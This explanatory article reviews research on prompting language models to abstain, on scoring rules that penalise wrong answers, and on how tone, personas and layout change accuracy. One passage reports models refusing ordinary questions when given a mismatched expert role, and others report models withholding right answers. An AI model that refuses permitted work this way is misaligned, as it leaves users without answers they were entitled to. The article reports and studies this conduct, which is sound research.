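Telling the model it may say "I don't know" gives limited help with obscure subjects. Zong and colleagues looked separately at the third of the PopQA questions whose answers have the least-visited Wikipedia pages. Adding the reward for abstaining and the principles lowered GPT-5 mini's error rate on the questions it answered from about 65% to 53%. The improvement was slightly larger than on the most popular third, but most of the model's answers were still wrong.

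### Results with other models and questions

The researchers repeated the experiment with five models on three sets of questions, making 15 combinations. SimpleQA Verified is a revised, 1,000-question version of SimpleQA. The table shows the share of given answers that were wrong, first with the question alone and then with the full prompt.

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
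| GPT-5 mini | 53.3% → 35.5% | 14.5% → 13.6% | 87.3% → 87.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.3% → 41.9% | 14.8% → 15.6% | 91.7% → 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.4% → 32.2% | 7.8% → 8.0% | 72.6% → 69.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% → 51.5% | 43.4% → 28.0% | 94.5% → 90.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0% → 70.5% | 59.3% → 46.3% | 95.9% → 93.4% |

The large gains on PopQA mostly did not carry over to the other datasets. On TriviaQA, the three stronger models made few errors to begin with, and two of them did slightly worse when allowed to say "I don't know". On SimpleQA Verified, the models could answer so few questions correctly that 70–93% of the answers they still gave were wrong.

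Abstention is not the main cause of the two big improvements on TriviaQA. A simpler version of the prompt, with no reward for abstaining and no principles, had already lowered Llama's error rate to 28.7%, even though Llama still answered 99.5% of the questions. Something else must explain that drop, perhaps the required answer format. Qwen's error rate also fell by more than its abstentions could account for.

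Zong and colleagues emphasize a more favorable result, that the full prompt had a higher abstention score than two simpler versions in 14 of the 15 combinations. The exception was GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA Verified. With the principles added, it withheld 45% of its wrong answers instead of 35%, but also 33% of its right answers instead of 17%. The other 14 results show that the prompt usually makes abstention better targeted, but not that it makes the remaining answers reliable.

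All five models are small or inexpensive, and the leading models of late 2026 may react differently, especially those that already abstain often without being told to.

### Does abstaining make a model useless?

A common objection to such prompts is that a model that keeps saying "I don't know" is no use to people who want answers. Whether this is true depends on how many of the withheld answers would have been correct.

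With the plain instruction, GPT-5 mini gave 227 fewer right answers and 453 fewer wrong ones per 1,000 PopQA questions than with the question alone. With the full prompt, it gave 89 fewer right answers and 317 fewer wrong ones, a much better ratio. Gemini gave 76 fewer right answers and 217 fewer wrong ones with the full prompt. Someone who would act on a wrong answer without checking it would probably accept any of these losses of right answers, while someone who checks every answer might prefer the model to always give one.

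The five models withheld fewer of their right answers on easier questions, only 1–7% on TriviaQA with the full prompt. But the objection is justified for Llama, which gave almost no answers under the plain instruction, and for GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA Verified. There, the plain instruction made it withhold about three-quarters of its right answers, and 82% of the answers it still gave were wrong.

As a compromise, users could ask the model to follow any "I don't know" with a guess, labeled as one, as in the two-stage format. Under the plain instruction, 78% of GPT-5 mini's answers on PopQA were right, compared with 36% of its guesses. The label therefore helps readers judge how far to trust a response, and no right answer is lost, though readers may ignore the label.

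Developers can set a confidence cutoff for withholding answers by testing the model on questions with known answers. For each possible cutoff, they measure the error rate among answers with stated confidence at or above it and add a margin for chance. They then pick the lowest cutoff at which this total stays within their target. In one example with GPT-5 mini, a target error rate of 30% meant showing only answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.76. This method works even if the stated confidence is poorly calibrated, but only if future questions resemble the test questions.

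### Questions that contain an invented detail

All the questions in those experiments had right answers. A user can also ask about something that doesn't exist, for instance after misreading a medical report. The model then has to detect that part of the question is false, as well as determine whether it has enough information to answer.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested this in a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*. They wrote 300 fictional patient cases, each with one made-up disease, symptom, sign or test, and gave them to six models. They counted an error whenever a model elaborated on the made-up detail as though it were real. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that the models confidently explained conditions and treatments that do not exist. Without safeguards, error rates reached 83%,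 according to Medical Economics (2025).

The researchers then added one line to the prompt, warning that the information provided might be inaccurate. The average error rate fell by a third, from about 66% to 44%, though Eyal Klang, one of the senior authors, describes this as cutting errors "nearly in half". They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. This brought no significant improvement, as one would expect if the model's most likely response already treats the invented term as real.

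Every case contained an invented detail, so the study can't show how often the warning makes a model doubt real details. The model might, for example, dismiss a real but very rare disease that a doctor asks about.

Newer models can do much better on a simpler version of this task. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models to classify 200 invented species of microbe and told them they could answer "NA" for unknown species. The models assigned an invented species to a group in 33.6% of responses, with rates ranging from 0.5% to 92% across models. GPT-5 rejected 97.5% of the names, while the small Llama 3.2 3B rejected only 8%. However, a species name on its own is easier to question than a detail within a patient's history. Because the test used only invented names, a model that answered "NA" to everything would also have had a perfect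 score.

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports on a February 2026 study that sent more than a million prompts to nine leading models. The models could still repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or in health discussions on social media.

Short reminders also reduce a related kind of error. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an experiment with 20 open models and 601 clinical cases in which an instruction could conflict with a patient's safety. Reminders to verify the request or refer it to someone else lowered the share of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. These models had to resist an unsafe instruction rather than notice an invented fact, so the size of the effect may differ for invented facts. In both studies, the reminder still left more than half of the errors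 in place.

An error rate also doesn't show much about how serious the errors are. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tested five models on 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. They point out that an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol each count as one error, although a clinician who acted on them would do very different things.

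### Questions that nobody could answer

Some questions have no definite answer because they leave out something essential. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the question doesn't mention. A good response would ask for the weight or explain how to calculate the dose.

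The researchers, from Meta, assembled 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some leave out necessary information. Others are unclear, rest on false premises, concern matters of opinion or events too recent for the model to know about, or have no known answer. For mathematics and science, they took ordinary test problems and deleted everything before the final question. The cafeteria problem used to illustrate chain-of-thought prompting would then still mention the apples used and bought, but not the 23 the cafeteria started with.

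The 20 models tested included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which are now old. When the models abstained, they were usually right to, but they often answered questions they should have declined or queried. They did nearly perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never abstained correctly on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better. Among Meta's Llama models, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average.

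Training models to reason made the problem worse. The researchers compared two reasoning models, s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained correctly 24% less often on average, even on mathematics and science. They often made up the missing information, and sometimes expressed doubt in the chain of thought but then gave a definite final answer. Letting them reason longer made them more accurate on answerable questions, but generally even less likely to abstain on unanswerable ones.

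A likely cause is that this training mostly uses problems with known solutions and rewards the model for reaching them, so it provides little training in recognizing unsolvable problems. In a separate series of models, with a version released after each training stage, the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers also reduced abstention. But reasoning models can abstain more often than their predecessors. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, although those questions do have answers.

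Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) to encourage abstention. It made the models abstain more often when they should, but did not solve the problem. They conclude that the models have a deeper difficulty reasoning about uncertainty, which a prompt can't fix. They used a small language model to identify which responses were abstentions, and its labels matched those of human annotators 88% of the time. That is accurate enough to detect a large difference between models, but not to rank models with similar scores.

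## Stating what a wrong answer costs

A prompt can include a rule for scoring the answer, for instance that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and "I don't know" earns nothing. In theory, the model can work out from this exactly how sure it has to be before it answers. The main case for such prompts comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a study in *Nature* by researchers from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology that grew out of the 2025 preprint *Why language models hallucinate*. The researchers want developers to state scoring rules in the tests they use to compare models. In their experiment, stating such a rule in the prompt improved the scores of four leading models, although all four still answered too often when the penalty was high.

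### Why models guess

The argument begins with a model that has been trained on text but not further trained as an assistant. Such a model states facts about as often as its training text does, even when that text didn't contain the fact in question.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a language model will be wrong from the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, then about 20% of the birthdays in new text from the same sources should be ones the model has not seen, according to a method that Alan Turing devised. The model can only guess at those, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

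The proof, in Kalai and colleagues' supplement, relies on the training text containing no information about a date it omits. Nothing would change if someone picked that date at random after training, so no training method can do better than chance on it, even if every statement in the training text is correct.

A more general version of the theorem covers other errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word. It uses the model's own probabilities to sort statements into true and false. If this method missorts 10% of a set of statements that is half true and half false, the model will write errors at least about 20% of the time.

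Both results assume that the model states facts roughly as often as its training text does. A model that abstains more often can avoid the errors, which is why OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable.

### Why tests reward guessing

Developers train their models further to remove such errors, and they use test scores to decide which methods and versions to keep. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, more than abstaining does.

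Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives credit for admitting uncertainty. Even its grading scale could score "I don't know" lower than an answer with factual errors. Separate tests for hallucination exist, but the researchers argue that the many tests of plain accuracy outweigh them. They propose keeping the existing tests but stating in each question the penalty for a wrong answer, an approach they call an "open rubric".

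### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and abstaining earns 0. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

This is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L).

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. At 60% confidence, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain.

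| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more than this sure | Average score for answering when 60% sure | Average score for answering when 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | 0.50 |

A reward for abstaining can set the same threshold. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model that is 60% sure gets 0.6 points on average by answering and 0.75 by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues used this form in their prompts because they considered it easier to understand. I-CALM used both a reward and a penalty, which together set its threshold at 70%.

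### What the wording changed

The experiment tested four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each model got the questions first alone, then with a scoring rule that specified the credit for abstaining and the percentage chance of being right below which the model should abstain.

The researchers also tried a consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently. It then gets the question with both answers and judges whether the answers agree. The user sees the first answer if they do and "I don't know" if they don't.

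This table shows average scores with a penalty of 1, so each score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. A model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Question only | Rule stated | Question only, with check | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
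| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule improved all four scores, by 0.03 for Gemini 3 Pro and by 0.20 for Grok 4. Without the rule, GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones, so they scored barely better than a model that never answers.

The check alone helped at least as much as the wording for every model except Grok 4, where the two were about equal. Once the check was in place, stating the rule added only 0.02 to 0.05. The two methods probably remove many of the same wrong answers. But the wording takes almost no extra computation, while the check requires three responses instead of one.

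### What the check costs in right answers

We can also calculate from the published scores how many right answers were lost because of the check when the prompt contained only the question. These figures are accurate to within about a percentage point.

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
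| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. Most users would probably accept that trade, but the model's accuracy falls from 49% to 42%. Kalai and colleagues see this as the obstacle to reducing hallucinations, because a developer who judges models by accuracy would reject the check. The remaining wrong answers include errors the model made both times.

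When the rule was stated, the check improved the scores at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, however, abstaining makes no sense, so the model used a different check and picked the better of its two answers.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. They would have scored higher by replying "I don't know" to every question. The check alone can raise a strong model's score above zero. Based on the shares in the table, Gemini 3 Pro with the check and no stated rule would score about 0.34 at a penalty of 3, while Claude Opus 4.5 would still score about −0.26.

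### Telling a model to guess

Models comply much more closely when told never to abstain. In the same study, GPT-5-mini without a stated rule got 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. When the prompt told it to make its best guess and never abstain, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and abstained on only 1.5%. It gave almost ten more wrong answers for every additional right one.

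The older o4-mini answered nearly every question with or without the instruction. When the prompt did not mention scoring, it got 20.6% right, more than GPT-5-mini. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead, at 21.8% to 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower score in the ordinary test therefore came from leaving more questions unanswered rather than from being less able to answer them.

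Adding "always give your best answer" to a prompt may undo much of a newer model's caution. This instruction is easier to follow than a confidence threshold, because the model doesn't have to estimate how likely it is to be right.

### Whether models respond to the number

To follow a stated threshold, a model needs a usable estimate of its chance of being right and has to compare that estimate with the threshold. A model can fail at even the simplest version of this. When OpenAI's researchers asked an open-source model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the model guessed wrong three times.

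The four models in the *Nature* experiment did respond somewhat to the number. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the threshold rose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more detail with older models, including GPT-4o. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and measured each model's confidence by the probability it gave its chosen option. In a later round, they told the models to answer only if they were more than a stated percentage sure, and varied that percentage from 0 to 100.

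GPT-4o abstained more often when the threshold was higher and when its confidence was lower, as it should, but it was much too cautious. On questions where its confidence was 80%, it should have kept answering until the threshold reached 80%, but it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 46%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions even when the threshold was 10%. Guessing randomly among four options is right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o never had a reason to abstain at that threshold.

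Part of this caution may come from the prompt, which made abstaining sound more useful than giving up by describing it as asking a better-informed model for advice. The wording also mattered for Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80% with GPT-4o's prompt. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Their results therefore show that Gemma can respond to a threshold, but not that it will when a user types one in.

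Other models hardly responded to penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, even the very hard ones in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's choice to answer or abstain was consistent with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling it to use its confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

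### Wording matters more than the threshold

Moon tested how much of a model's abstention comes from the threshold and how much from the rest of the prompt. The main experiment used the scoring rule from the *Nature* study on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 factual questions. Every prompt with a threshold set it at 75%.

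| Added to the question | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| The scoring rule | 20% |
| The same rule as points won and lost | 24% |
| A paraphrase that lists the points for each outcome | 35% |
| A paraphrase that gives only the threshold | 10% |
| The scoring rule and a request for a short reply | 9% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| The scoring rule and a request to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

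Prompts with the same threshold produced abstention rates from 9% to 91%. Changing the threshold had very little effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowered average abstention, although a higher threshold should never make a model answer more. The drop was 0.8 points with the request to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", and 5.5 points without it.

Abstention was already above 90% with the request in place, so it had little room to rise. But it also rose by no more than 3.4 points in four other models that abstained on only 38–66% of the questions. Eight more models, with up to 32 billion parameters, generally behaved similarly.

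Moon then gave each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold, so that it had nothing to estimate, and asked it whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Some relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated probability, so the test does not completely isolate how well they compare the probability with the threshold. Qwen3-14B did better, at 0.46, but a higher threshold still made little difference when it had to judge its own answers.

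These models are much smaller than those in the *Nature* study, and their results may not hold for leading models. Still, the results suggest that naming "I don't know" as an acceptable reply matters more than the exact percentage in the prompt. They also mean that frequent abstention doesn't show that a model is following a threshold.

### What happens inside the model

Models may fail to follow a threshold because they have no internal signal of how likely they are to be right, or because that signal has too little influence on the reply. Two studies of models' internal activity suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right.

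Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's internal activity on questions where it was confident with its activity on questions where it was not. They then added the difference to its activity on new questions, or subtracted it. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest push toward high confidence. A signal related to confidence therefore helps cause the decision to abstain.

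Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why models answer questions that have no answer or lack necessary information. They measured how strongly ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, leaned toward answering or abstaining just before writing the first word. The models leaned less toward answering when a question was unanswerable, so they had some information about the problem, but they still leaned toward answering on 27% of those questions.

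The researchers traced this to a small set of the model's components, typically about 5%. The components that push toward answering tend to act in earlier layers. Those that push toward abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small program that used the activity of these components to decide whether to answer was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own leaning. It also cut abstention on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%.

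Nguyen and colleagues stated no thresholds, and they studied unanswerable questions rather than wrong answers to answerable ones. Their results therefore don't explain why stating a 75% threshold in the prompt fails to change when a model answers. But they make it plausible that a model can have information about its own uncertainty that prompting doesn't get it to use when deciding whether to answer.

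### Applying the threshold with software

If a model answers even when its stated confidence is low, software can hide those answers, as in the comparison with I-CALM. The penalty for a wrong answer then determines the confidence level below which answers are hidden.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues applied this method to their results afterwards. At high penalties on HLE, GPT-5 mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining, partly because their stated confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 89%.

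A separately trained judge can do better. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared several methods with Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 65% and 85%. With a prompt that stated the threshold, the model answered 79% of TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong, so it scored below zero. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether an answer was right, and showed only the answers it rated above the threshold. This version answered 31% of the questions and got 14.5% of those wrong. It scored slightly above zero on TriviaQA but below zero on a second set of questions, NQ-Open.

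Both methods need an extra step after each answer, and the trained judge also needs thousands of answers marked right or wrong. That may be practical for a company with a narrow range of questions, but not for someone typing into a chat window.

### Objections to the incentive account

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. A model could learn to be careful only when a prompt mentions a penalty. They suggest tests could also leave the penalty unstated and measure whether a model accounts for how serious an error would be. A wrong elevator capacity, for example, matters more than a wrong guess at what an acronym stands for. They also note that their categories of right, wrong and abstained leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1998", which may be what a user wants.

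The experiment also involved no model training. It shows that tests with penalties would favor the consistency check, but not that adopting such tests would lead developers to build models that guess less. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution made it look less accurate than o4-mini, which suggests that the pressure from accuracy scores is not overwhelming.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure they observed to a deep tendency to answer, which instructions do not change. This is compatible with the incentive account, because training that rewards guessing could have produced the tendency. But the two explanations lead to different expectations about prompts. If the tendency is in the model's parameters, stating the penalty in a test will reveal the problem, but developers will have to change the training to fix it.

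The few attempts to do so have had mixed results. Moon trained a small model, OLMo 3 7B, on decisions at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a more lenient threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training. After training on four thresholds, it correctly answered more often at lower thresholds, responding to 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered 93% of questions at the 75% threshold.

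Terven and colleagues tried four versions of a training method that rewarded Qwen3-14B for right answers and penalized it for wrong ones, with three training runs of each. On TriviaQA, all four versions scored far better on average than the untrained model with the threshold prompt, but still scored close to zero, the score for always abstaining. Making the penalty depend on the stated threshold brought no consistent benefit over keeping it fixed. This kind of training compares several responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. The researchers point out that if the model answers every time, a higher threshold lowers the score of every response by the same amount. The comparison stays the same, so the model learns nothing about the penalty for errors until it starts to abstain on some attempts.

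## Whether a prompt that works once works elsewhere

A prompt copied from a published test or a colleague may have to work on other questions of the same kind, on a different task, on another company's model and on later versions of the same model. It can succeed in one of these cases and fail in the others. I-CALM's large gains on PopQA mostly did not carry over to two other sets of factual questions, and step-by-step prompts helped with arithmetic far more than with general knowledge.

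### "Please" and "I order you"

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the first in the Wharton series on prompting, tested politeness and answer formats. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answered each of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times under each of four prompts. The baseline prompt told the model to present its answer in a fixed format ("The correct answer is ..."), and a second prompt left that instruction out. The other two opened with "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question."

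Using "please" instead of "I order" in a prompt changed GPT-4o's share of right answers by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. With 100 tries per prompt, chance would rarely produce a gap much larger than 20 points, so these differences are almost certainly real.

Across the whole set, the differences between the two wordings largely canceled out. GPT-4o answered the same share of questions correctly in all 100 tries whether the prompt said "please" or gave an order. The share it answered correctly in at least 51 tries was 4 points higher with the order, which could be chance. For GPT-4o mini, that share was 6.6 points higher with "please", the only clear difference between the two wordings in six comparisons.

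The format instruction had a more consistent effect. Without it, the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o mini. Meincke and colleagues call formatting consistently important, but that conclusion depends on this strict standard. The share answered correctly in at least 51 tries fell by 1.5 points for one model and rose by 1.5 for the other. The instruction therefore made answers steadier but did not greatly increase the number of questions the models usually got right.

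### Why a few questions mislead

If adding "please" to one question gets a better answer, the user has learned only about that question. Even a result from fifty questions may not hold for others. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions with answers, then put each question to GPT-4o in five tones, from very polite to very rude ("You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"). Over ten runs, accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% to 84.8%.

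That difference amounts to two questions out of 50. It still easily passed a test of statistical significance, because the researchers compared the ten runs with one another and every run used the same questions. Suppose a rude opening makes the model always answer correctly one question it used to always get wrong, and changes nothing else. Accuracy then rises by two points in all ten runs, and the gain looks nearly certain under the test. The test shows that the gain would probably recur on those 50 questions, but it provides almost no evidence about a different 50.

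In this case, the gain did not recur on the same questions either. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, a longer paper with the same short title, ran them again in February 2026:

| Tone | GPT-4o, first study | GPT-4o, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

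The steady rise had disappeared, and neutral wording now came last. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime without changing its name, or some detail of the setup may have differed, but the cause hardly matters to someone relying on the first result.

A larger test found little effect of tone. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six subjects. Very rude prompts generally did slightly worse than neutral or very polite ones, the reverse of the first 50-question result. The difference was statistically significant only in some humanities subjects, for GPT and Llama, and it mostly faded when the researchers pooled the subjects. They calculated their margins of error from the differences between questions, which is the right basis for predicting results on new ones.

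### Threats on four models

Some guides recommend threatening the model. Dobariya and Kumar (2026) used 570 MMLU questions to test seven tones, including flattery and threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you."

In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) then tested the same four models on 570 MMLU questions with new wordings for each tone. This time they told the models to show their reasoning step by step. The table gives the accuracy with a threat minus the accuracy with neutral wording, in percentage points.

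| Model | First experiment | With new wordings and step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 | −1.2 |

The effect changed direction for three of the four models. In the first experiment, a threat slightly helped Gemini 2.5 Flash but clearly hurt a cheaper model in the same family, so the result for one model didn't predict the result even for a closely related one. The second experiment changed both the threat and the request for reasoning, so it is unclear which change removed GPT-5-nano's 11-point loss. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may switch a model between modes of reasoning, but they describe this idea as speculative.

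With step-by-step reasoning, switching among the seven tones changed accuracy by less than three points in every model, but it had a large effect on the length of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 1,222 tokens per answer with the neutral wording and 2,195 with the polite one. A developer billed by the token would have paid for about 80% more output with the polite wording and received slightly less accurate answers.

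### Telling the model it is an expert

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have encouraged users to assign the model a role, such as "math teacher" or "tax expert". According to Wharton's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, the fourth report in the series tested this advice with six models on nearly 200 PhD-level questions and 300 similarly demanding ones. Expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy. Matching the role to the subject, such as using a "physics expert" for physics questions, also made little difference.

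Bad roles did have an effect. Accuracy fell in four of the six models when the prompt asked for the answer a toddler would give. When the prompt assigned the wrong kind of expert, some models declined to answer for lack of expertise, sometimes in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports a worse result on MMLU, also with six models. Every version of the expert role lowered accuracy, though the shortest lowered it least. But a "Safety Monitor" role raised the share of harmful requests the models refused, by as much as 17.7 percentage points on one test. Whether a role improves the answers depends on what the tester measures. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the Wharton report, says roles remain very useful for shaping an answer's tone and presentation.

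### How much of the sensitivity is real

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues gave early evidence that trivial changes to a prompt matter. They kept the instructions and examples the same and changed only the layout, such as colons, spaces, line breaks, capital letters and the numbering of options. In one extreme case, Llama-2-13B's accuracy on a task varied by 76 points between equivalent layouts, but the median gap between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 points across models and tasks.

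How well a layout worked for one model was only weakly correlated with how well it worked for another. When one Llama-2 model beat another by at least two points under one layout, switching to a different layout put the other model ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* cites a similar finding from 2022 that the best order of worked examples for one model often wasn't the best for another.

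Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Many studies score an answer by searching for an exact string or by comparing the probabilities the model gives the listed options. Sclar and colleagues mostly used the second method. Either method can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in another form.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates. Under the usual scoring, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% on a set of school science questions, depending on the template. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the right one, Gemma's accuracy had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point across the templates. The average correlation between the templates' rankings of the four open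 models also rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

The scoring doesn't explain everything, however. For each question set, human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 88% of the SimpleQA questions but only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. On the rest of GPQA Diamond's hard science questions, the answers switched between right and wrong from one template to another, although the average scores hardly changed. Meincke and colleagues found the same pattern with "please" and "I order".

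If a company's software, like a rigid scoring method, accepts an answer only in a fixed form, a correct answer in another form still causes a failure. For that use, the larger estimates of sensitivity may be the relevant ones.

Prompt sensitivity is falling but has not disappeared. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that it decreases as models in a series get larger, that models trained to follow instructions nearly always have less of it, and that adding one worked example reduces it substantially. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) reports that the later models depend less on carefully chosen examples, but that their behavior can still change with the phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools.

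### Prompts tuned for one model and used on another

Developers can use software that rewrites a prompt many times, tries each version on sample questions and keeps the best. Running that prompt on a second model directly tests whether it works there too.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested whether prompts tuned on one model help another, using chess puzzles and recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Of 49 combinations of source and recipient models, 31 improved on average, 16 got worse and 2 stayed the same. In one case, a prompt tuned on a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%.

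Results on other tasks were less encouraging. When *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved tuned prompts from one model to another, accuracy at judging whether one statement follows from another fell by 1.4% on average. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 usually also helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1, but generally less than they helped DeepSeek-V3. In a few cases they did worse than the untuned prompt.

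Whether a prompt works on a second model can depend on that model's size. *PMPO* (2025) used a task in which the model decides whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point.

| Model answering | With its own tuned prompt | With the prompt tuned for Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 77.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.0% | 95.6% |

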